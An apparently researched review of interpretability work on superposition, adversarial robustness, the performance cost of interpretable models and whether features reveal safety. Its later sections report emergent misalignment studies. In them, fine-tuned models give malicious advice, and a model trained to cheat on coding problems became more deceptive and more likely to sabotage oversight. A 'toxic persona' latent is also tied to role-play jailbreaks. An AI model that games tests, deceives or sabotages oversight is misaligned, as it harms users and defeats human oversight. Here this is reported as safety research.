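In a small artificial network the true features are known, so superposition can be measured and controlled. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, varying the sparsity of the features to control the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

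Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and interference was on average about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Varying the rarity of features also changes the test data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided this by varying the layer's width. Their small linear networks had to pick the class with the most evidence, as in the example above. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. With the width fixed, adding classes made the networks steadily less robust.

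They also worked out which attack should succeed. If $W_e$ is the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the true class and the attacker's class, the most efficient change is proportional to:

$$W_e^{T}(w_k - w_j)$$

In the two-unit example, this raises the snout, lowers red and raises the curve by equal amounts, which is the attack described above. The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Attacks designed for one network also fooled another if the two networks' features were arranged in the same way. When correlations in the data forced networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 per cent when the inputs were uncorrelated.

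These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say the experiments do not show that it is necessary, and a network without superposition could still be vulnerable for other reasons.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. They trained SAEs on four stages of each network and found that, for the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. They inferred that the more robust networks have less superposition, since features that are more numerous and overlap more should be harder for an SAE to separate.

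They can think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error, but discarding information could. A network that does this may have activations that vary along fewer directions, and such activations are easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

In a second test, they attacked the network and counted active latents. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. FGSM raised it only to 128. But the SAEs were trained on ordinary images, and unfamiliar activations might switch on extra latents for reasons other than interference.

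Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network. Their ResNet18 results are therefore evidence about whether robustness reduces superposition, but not about whether superposition causes vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification in vision transformers, which forced the directions for different classes to overlap. They then measured how attacks affected classes other than the true class and the attacker's target. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions correlated with these side effects at 0.89 when the layer had 2 units, but only at 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class.

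This is evidence about the form attacks take, not how often they succeed. Some match is also expected, because PGD calculates its changes to the input from gradients that pass through those same class directions. The narrowest layer also cut accuracy on unattacked inputs from 89 to 59 per cent.

### Counting effective features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on networks of many sizes and found that it often fails.

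Their measure starts from an SAE. For each latent $i$, they divide its total activation over many inputs by the total for all latents, which gives its share, $p_i$. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, turn it into a number of effective features, $F$, and divide by the number of units, $N$:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i} \qquad\qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features. If one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, they count as about 2.6. In a layer of two units, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Any value above 1 indicates superposition. In artificial networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a version calculated from the network's weights.

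Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training of increasing strength to networks that classified digits, items of clothing or small photographs. The effect depended on how hard the task was and how much room the network had:

- With two classes, the number of effective features usually rose, to as much as twice the original. With ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent.
- Single-layer networks with only 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.
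- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. In a network a quarter as wide, the late gains disappeared.

They conclude that a network with spare capacity resists adversarial inputs by adding features, while one with little spare capacity does so by dropping them. In three-class tasks, however, mild adversarial training sometimes added features and stronger training then removed them, which they can't explain.

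This doesn't necessarily contradict the ImageNet results. With 1,000 classes, ImageNet is a demanding task for a ResNet18, so Bereska and colleagues' account would predict fewer features there. The two studies also measured different things. A robust network could spread its activation over more latents, which raises $F$, and still be easier for an SAE to reconstruct. A higher $F$ doesn't always mean more interference, because features need not overlap while $F$ is below the number of units.

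$F$ also doesn't measure interpretability. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and they suggest it does so by making each feature occupy several units. Fewer features therefore don't guarantee clearer units. They leave open why robust networks seem more interpretable, but suggest that richer features closer to human concepts may replace uninterpretable shortcuts, which could happen even as the number of features grows.

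### Does robust training simply drop features?

Elimadi proposes a simpler explanation that combines the two accounts. In it, adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

The test used the same kind of artificial network, with 100 features and 20 units. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them robust, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them.

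The match is exact, but the set-up makes it hard to avoid. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average size of the input, and the 30 strong features accounted for nearly all of that size. At the highest sparsity tested, the budget was roughly five times the full value of a non-robust feature, so an attacker could swamp any of them. Non-robust features in real images are fragile but useful for classification, whereas here they were merely faint. Elimadi acknowledges that this is an approximation and that the idea needs testing in real networks. The idea also can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the cases in which Bereska and colleagues saw features increase.

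### Noise and wrong labels

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared how polysemantic and monosemantic features cope with errors that, unlike adversarial inputs, nobody designed. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels and fitted a simple classifier to its final features. To make the features more monosemantic, they either trained the network so that its final features could never be negative, which leaves most of them at zero for any image, or passed ordinary features through an SAE.

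To test the classifier, they gave a share of its training images random wrong labels. These are the accuracies on correctly labelled test images from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

| Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| SAE | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

A model can learn even when 90 per cent of labels are wrong, because the right label is still the most common one for each class, at 10 per cent compared with about 0.9 per cent for each of the others. The monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy with clean labels and raised it by up to 13.7 points with noisy ones. They also did better when the test images contained random noise or were sketches or stylised pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

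Both methods make features sparse as well as monosemantic, and sparsity alone might explain the gains. If few features are active for each image, a classifier may have fewer ways to memorise the image's wrong label. The researchers would have needed to test equally sparse features that people could not interpret to separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments because it uses an odd measure of how well a unit separates two classes. The task is to say whether $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and the proof compares a monosemantic unit, which stores only $x_1$, with a polysemantic one, which stores $x_1 - x_2$. The measure is the difference between the class averages divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The monosemantic unit scores higher once a quarter of the labels are wrong. But doubling every activation halves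 the score, although it makes no difference to a classifier. If we remove the effect of scale by dividing by a typical standard deviation instead, the polysemantic unit still scores higher at that noise level, by 0.88 to 0.65, as we would expect, since the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ gives the answer exactly.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar idea on the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat, since further training can erode a model's safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task raised the average score for harmful responses from 4.83 to 7.90, while a version that kept the updates sparse lowered it to 3.53. On a general set of instructions, the two versions were almost equal, at 6.12 and 6.04. The study measured how sparse the updates were but didn't test whether people could interpret them.

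### Selectivity helps against attacks and hurts against corruption

Of these researchers, only Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measured both kinds of robustness while directly controlling a property of the units. They rewarded or penalised class selectivity during training, as in their earlier work, and then tested the networks on adversarial attacks and on natural corruptions, which are changes such as blur or noise that are not tailored to the network.

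Reducing selectivity made networks more accurate on corrupted images. A ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. A ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15, and a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 improved on 14 of 19. Lower selectivity can also raise accuracy on clean images, but the results were similar when Leavitt and Morcos allowed for this. Improving robustness also seems to reduce selectivity, as a training method designed to make networks more robust lowered it slightly.

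The result reversed under FGSM and PGD attacks, and networks with lower selectivity were easier to fool. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that in these networks more units respond to any given change in the input, and respond more consistently, which an attacker can exploit. In highly selective networks, the gradient varies more from unit to unit and from image to image. Because both attacks rely on gradients, these networks may only look more robust because their gradients are less useful to an attacker. Testing them with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help to settle this.

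The result for corruptions seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose monosemantic features were more robust to noise. The measures are similar, since Zhang and colleagues score a feature by the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class. But they changed only the final features, while Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network. Neither study tested it directly, but units specialised for one class may help at the end of a network, where it chooses a class, and do harm earlier, where several classes share the same edges and textures.

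### Which robustness goes with which measure

The answer depends on both the measure and the threat:

| Measure | Adversarial attacks | Noise and natural corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of generated images | Clearer in robust networks | Not tested |
| Stability of class maps | More stable maps go with more robustness | Not tested |
| Superposition | Causes vulnerability in toy models, mixed results in real ones | Less is better in a toy model |
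| Class selectivity throughout the network | Higher is better | Lower is better |
| Monosemantic final features | Not tested | Higher is better |

The top two rows are the usual grounds for saying that robust models are more interpretable, but both are close to measuring robustness itself, since they depend on how the network responds to changes in its input. A more direct test would be to ask people to predict when the units of robust and ordinary networks will activate, which none of these studies did. Until someone does, a clear picture of a robust network's unit is better evidence that the network ignores small input changes than that people understand the unit.

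## Does building a model to be interpretable cost it performance?

Most of the studies so far measured interpretability in models that developers had built for other purposes. Researchers can also build a network to be more interpretable and then test whether it performs worse. Leavitt and Morcos did this with class selectivity. Other experiments have tried to make neurons monosemantic, remove most of a network's connections, or route its answers through labelled concepts.

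Superposition is the main reason to expect an interpretable model to perform worse. In the earlier example, a two-unit layer that stored a snout, red and a curve in superposition failed on only one picture in a hundred. If each unit may represent only one feature, the layer has to drop one of the three. If it drops the curve, it fails on the one picture in ten that contains a curve. Adding a third unit would prevent both kinds of failure but would make the layer bigger.

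Forbidding superposition therefore makes a model either less accurate or larger. If the model only has to be larger, interpretability reduces performance at fixed compute, but a developer with a larger budget can make up the difference. Some tasks might also require computations that nobody can put in understandable form, in which case interpretable models would perform worse on them at any budget.

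### Monosemantic neurons in toy models

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a case in which monosemantic neurons did not reduce performance. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, with about eight features active at a time, and trained small networks to recover the features. Most of the networks they describe had 1,024 neurons. They presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total activation across all 512.

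Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. These neurons had negative biases, which keep weak interference from activating a neuron. When the experimenters started every network with biases of about −1, all of them became highly monosemantic, with slightly lower loss. On another task, calculating absolute values, more monosemantic networks also had lower loss.

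But these networks had twice as many neurons as features, so there was little need for features to share neurons. Adding neurons made networks more monosemantic but took more computation, and a simple attempt to reduce that computation by making the weights sparse raised the loss substantially. The result also depended on sparse inputs. Once a typical input had about 64 active features, equal to the number of values used to store them, more neurons had to be polysemantic.

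### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried a similar idea at OpenAI on language models trained to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, usually over the first half, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network. They also kept only about one in four activations.

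To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it, which they call a circuit. Every neuron and channel had an on/off switch, and an optimiser adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number left on. Switching a part off fixed its activation at its average over ordinary text. They counted a model as more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

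Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training task. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

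Reading another circuit exposed a weakness in the model. The model detected nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and long nested lists did make the model close one bracket instead of two. They also caused this error in dense models of similar ability, which are less interpretable.

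Small circuits are not always easy to understand. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other things. The circuits also fall short on a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit take varied values from ordinary text instead of their averages.

### The price of sparse weights

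With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the model's loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider model has more places to put its connections. Ten connections can be arranged among 100 places in about 2 × 10¹³ ways, but among 1,000 places in about 3 × 10²³ ways. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes it easier to trace.

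Using extra compute to train on more text lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. How interpretable a model appeared depended on the measure. Gao and colleagues tested whether the exact strength of each node in a circuit mattered by restricting the node to two values, which generally did less harm to models with more nonzero weights.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Many neurons became inactive during training, and better methods that kept them useful might reduce this gap. But graphics processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on other work. The researchers argue that even specialised chips would not close the gap, because connecting any weight to any other part takes up space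 on the chip. They do not expect these models to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They also tried to avoid the loss in performance by training a sparse model to mirror an existing dense one, with small networks translating between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. If this worked on harder tasks, people could use the dense model and study the sparse one, but the results are preliminary.

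### Can people explain a single weight?

A readable circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do on other text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single nonzero weights across ordinary text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs to identify those places. One successful program checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

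To test a program, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except at the positions where the program predicted it mattered, and then did the reverse. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only at the predicted positions leaves a rise of 1, those positions account for 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 8, they account for 20 per cent. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passed if its best program scored at least 0.75 and selected no more than half of all positions.

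These are the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed on text not used to write the programs:

| Model | One sample of new text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so the gap isn't just due to dense models having weights that matter less.

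Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the weights that are zero. Most of the nonzero weights, the only ones that affect the model's output, had no reliable explanation. The programs could test only for patterns in nearby words, so they may have missed some explanations. Even a successful explanation describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

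### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights alone and limited how many neurons could be active at once. They trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons and the limit on activity. They then calculated automated interpretability scores for 100 neurons from each of four models, with guessing scoring 0.5:

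| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The interpretable sparse model performed at least as well as the second dense model, but it needed eight times as many neurons. Width alone explains little of its high score, because the equally wide dense model scored much lower.

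The researchers fitted a formula to the loss of all 35 models, where $M$ is proportional to the number of neurons per layer and $K$ is the number active at once:

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Cutting $K$, the number of active neurons, from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The researchers suggest that large interpretable models may not have to sacrifice performance. They point to mixture-of-experts models, which add neurons with little extra compute by using only some groups of them for each word, though they note that the neurons in those models remain polysemantic. Their own design has to calculate every neuron's activation to find the eight largest, so wider layers still take more compute. In the widest model with eight active neurons, 23 per cent of neurons were almost never active, so adding neurons may bring diminishing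 returns.

### Inhibit or encourage monosemantic neurons?

Researchers also disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt a model. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposes that large models perform well partly because they have fewer of these neurons. In Pythia models, switching off a neuron specific to French raised the loss on French text less in larger models than in smaller ones. This could also mean that larger models have more neurons that can do the same job.

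They looked for neurons with rare, extreme activations. If $z$ is a neuron's current activation, $\bar{z}$ its past average and $S^2$ its variance, its score is:

$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

If a neuron's activations have an average of 1 and a variance of 4, an activation of 7 scores 9. The main experiments replaced the highest-scoring activation in each batch with the neuron's average and reversed the training signal so that the neuron would respond less strongly next time. Without the reversal, substituting the average can train the neuron to respond more strongly.

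The gains were small. BERT's average on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 after tuning. Three image models improved by 0 to 0.2 percentage points without tuning. A rainfall model's mean absolute error fell from 1,003.41 to 1,003.25, or 998.81 after tuning.

It is also doubtful that lower monosemanticity caused the gains. After one training update, the average monosemanticity score fell by 0.013 per cent, against 0.003 per cent in ordinary training. Each update was small, so the total change could have been larger. But a simpler version of the method raised the score and still improved BERT's average to 79.8. Replacing extreme activations may help as dropout does, by stopping a network from relying too much on one neuron.

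Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, made the opposite recommendation. They first pointed out that monosemanticity doesn't fall steadily as models get larger. On a measure that combines a neuron's bias with the size of its incoming weights, Pythia-410M scored above Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B scored below Pythia-1.4B. Two larger versions of GPT-2 also scored above a smaller one.

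They then studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour responses that people prefer. DPO raised the same measure in the early layers of GPT-2 models. For Llama models, which have no bias terms, they measured how much activations differed between inputs, using one minus the cosine similarity. DPO raised this too, and adding a penalty on similar activations improved the results of preference training.

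Both groups use the usual definition of a monosemantic neuron, but neither group's main measure tests whether a neuron meets it. A neuron that activates strongly for French and for chess notation could score highly on Wang and colleagues' measure, because both are rare. Yan and colleagues' similarity measure does not depend on individual neurons. In the earlier example, the activations for lamps and beds have a cosine similarity of zero both before and after the rotation, although only the original units are monosemantic.

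The two results are therefore compatible. Suppressing extreme activations may help when fine-tuning for a task, while making activations more varied may help preference training. Neither result shows whether neurons that people can understand improve performance. The "capacity" that Yan and colleagues link to monosemanticity is mainly alignment with preferences, not general ability.

### An interpretable model with eight billion weights

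*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a January 2026 survey, reports that models built to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. The developer Guide Labs challenged this view with Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one.

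Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits its activations into three parts. The first comes from about 33,000 concepts with labels, the second from about three times as many that the model learns without labels, and the third is a remainder that neither set captures. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the three contributions:

$$\text{score} = \text{labelled} + \text{unlabelled} + \text{remainder}$$

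The researchers compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which other developers had trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The last column leaves out the two mathematics tests:

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
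| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as competitive because its average score is within about 10 per cent of the other models' mean. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from the mathematics tests, a subject the researchers emphasised late in training. Without those tests, it scores lowest of the seven models. The models also differ in data, compute and training method, so comparing their scores can't show how much the concept module reduces performance.

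A better test is a series of smaller models that the researchers trained with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report a small drop in performance that doesn't grow with scale. In their fitted curves, loss falls faster with compute when the module is present, with an exponent of −0.070 compared with −0.060 for models that predict the next word. They attribute this partly to the module's fixed size. It makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest models but 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, so it handicaps small models most. The compute figures also leave out the work of labelling over a trillion tokens with concepts.

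The model is only partly interpretable. The labelled and unlabelled concepts together supply 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to its word scores, and a remainder supplies the rest. If the labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and remainder contributed 3, 4 and 1 to a word's score, the concepts' share would be 87.5 per cent, but the labelled ones would supply only 37.5 per cent. Removing the remainder would raise the concepts' share to 100 per cent, but when the researchers tried this in smaller models, performance worsened too much, so they kept the remainder.

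They also report that interpretability improves with scale. Three of their four measures track things the model was trained to do, such as identifying labelled concepts, so improvement there is unsurprising. The fourth is more informative because training did not directly reward it. It is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the words a concept promotes match its label. This rating also rose with compute in the smaller models, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77.

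### A cost or a limit?

At fixed compute, the loss of performance is clearest for models with sparse weights, and it is large. A developer with 100 times the compute might match a dense model, but a competitor could use the same compute to train a better dense one. Steerling-8B suggests that a less demanding kind of interpretability reduces performance much less.

No experiment has found a limit that more compute can't remove. In the toy models, the drop in performance disappeared with enough neurons, and wider weight-sparse transformers improved on both measures. But these models were small and their tasks were simple. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that a little superposition is always an advantage, and that more capable models do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. Steerling-8B's remainder could reflect either a limit of this kind or too small a set of concepts.

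Comparing interpretable and ordinary models at several sizes would help settle the question. If the interpretable model always needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the compute penalty is large but fixed. If the multiple keeps growing, the performance gap will widen however much compute developers use. If the interpretable model's loss stops falling while the ordinary model's continues to fall, there is a limit to how well the interpretable model can perform. The smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained show no sign of a growing penalty, but they all kept the uninterpreted remainder. The published range for weight-sparse transformers, 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, does not show how the multiple changes with size.

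## Do interpretable features show whether a model is safe?

Developers might accept some loss of performance if interpretable models behaved better, or if people could catch unsafe behaviour by reading particular features. Nearly all the evidence is about reading particular features.

### Are more interpretable models better aligned?

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores a range of models on both their safety and the interpretability of their features. A researcher could add interpretability scores to an existing safety comparison. For example, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models from 13 families by how often attacks on them succeed. Colin and colleagues compared interpretability with "alignment" across six models, but they meant agreement with human perception, not good behavior.

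The closest thing to a direct test comes from Yan and colleagues, who found that preference training raised their rough proxies for monosemanticity. But the responses people prefer aren't always safe. Also, when the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset about toxicity, their measure rose quickly and then fell as training continued, which they attribute to overfitting.

Results on capability can't fill the gap. Capability is what a model can do, whereas safety depends on what it does, and a model that writes better code can also write better malware. Even a known correlation between capability and safety would settle little. If interpretability correlates with capability at $a$, and capability correlates with safety at $b$, the correlation between interpretability and safety can lie anywhere in the range:

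$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Across the 835 image models, interpretability correlated with accuracy at −0.54. If accuracy correlated with safety at 0.5 (an invented figure), the correlation between interpretability and safety could be anything from −1.00 to 0.46.

Average interpretability may also not track safety closely. A short period of extra training can make a well-behaved model malicious, and researchers can describe the model before and after with the same dictionary of features. The training changes which features are active but leaves them about as readable as before.

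### How bad advice spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. They then asked each copy 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

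Training on any of the sets of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the effect.

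Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. Misalignment spread here too, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. They suggest that the model already had some representation of a generally bad character, which training could easily strengthen. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

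### Finding the persona latents

To look for such a character, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text like the model's pretraining data. They ran the model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

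The strongest latent was the "toxic persona". The texts that activate it most are usually the speech of morally questionable characters, and it also activates on role-play jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards by having it play a role). Steering towards this latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

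Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining. When the model is later trained on examples of bad advice, strengthening the characters most likely to give such advice helps it fit those examples. The model also picks up those characters' other habits.

This is good evidence that reading features can explain unsafe behaviour, but it is less encouraging for finding danger by searching feature descriptions. Six of the other nine latents related to sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews. One was described as "first person narrative" and another covered miscellaneous fiction. A reviewer looking for words like "harm" or "deceit" would have missed both, and only steering showed that they mattered.

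The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it produce more factual errors, while a latent for satire could produce factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

### Warning before the tests

The toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from all the aligned ones. This was partly to be expected, because they chose the latent for its behaviour in some of the same models.

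They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The models showed no misalignment on the 44 questions until 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad, but the latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model that learned to cheat on coding problems. Its misalignment score on the 44 questions was 0 per cent, but the latent was more active than before, and broader tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

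An internal signal could be valuable because behavioural tests often miss rare events. If each answer a model gives has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no malicious ones.

But the mixture experiment varied the amount of bad data and did not track whether models with an active latent later misbehaved. It shows that the latent responds to less bad data than the questions do, and a model trained on 5 per cent bad data might never have caused harm. A developer would also need to decide in advance how large a rise in the latent's activation should count as an alarm.

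Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before brief, narrow training. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic latents were still in the top 100, but they needed a test of the known misbehaviour to confirm which latents caused it.

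### Most of what changes is not about alignment

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They improved the comparison by pairing each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same area, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. The misaligned models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and the models trained on good advice did so less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

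They used the latents' descriptions to sort the 200 that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most had no visible connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular words. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play had risen, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant had fallen.

The size of a latent's change did not predict its effect when steered. Its description did, to some extent. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 latents per model whose descriptions seemed relevant and compared them with 50 random ones from the same group of strongly shifted latents. For each latent they took the highest rate of misalignment it could produce while keeping answers coherent:

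| Model | Chosen by description | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

This is one of the clearest tests of whether reading features helps, because it varies only the description and keeps the size of the change roughly constant. Descriptions helped a great deal but were far from reliable, since only 20 per cent of the chosen latents produced any misalignment. The latent with the strongest effect, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent for fine-tuning.

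A latent that can produce misalignment isn't necessarily what produced it in the fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues steered the misaligned Qwen and Gemma 2 models away from their strongest latents, but this didn't consistently repair them. Steering away from other latents worked much better, and for one latent in Gemma 2 it brought misalignment close to 1 per cent in all three subject areas.

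### Blocking the latents

If a few latents carry the misalignment, a developer might stop it by preventing them from growing during fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B. They selected latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the model again with a penalty for each latent that had risen:

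$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \,\text{ReLU}(z_{new} - z_{old})^2$$

Here $z_{old}$ is the latent's activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $z_{new}$ is its activation in the model under training. An increase from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.09$\lambda$, while a decrease from 0.2 to 0.1 gives none. For latents whose activation had fallen in the misaligned model, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

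The test was demanding because the model was supposed to learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming malicious elsewhere. Latents identified using financial advice worked for six subjects. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4 per cent.

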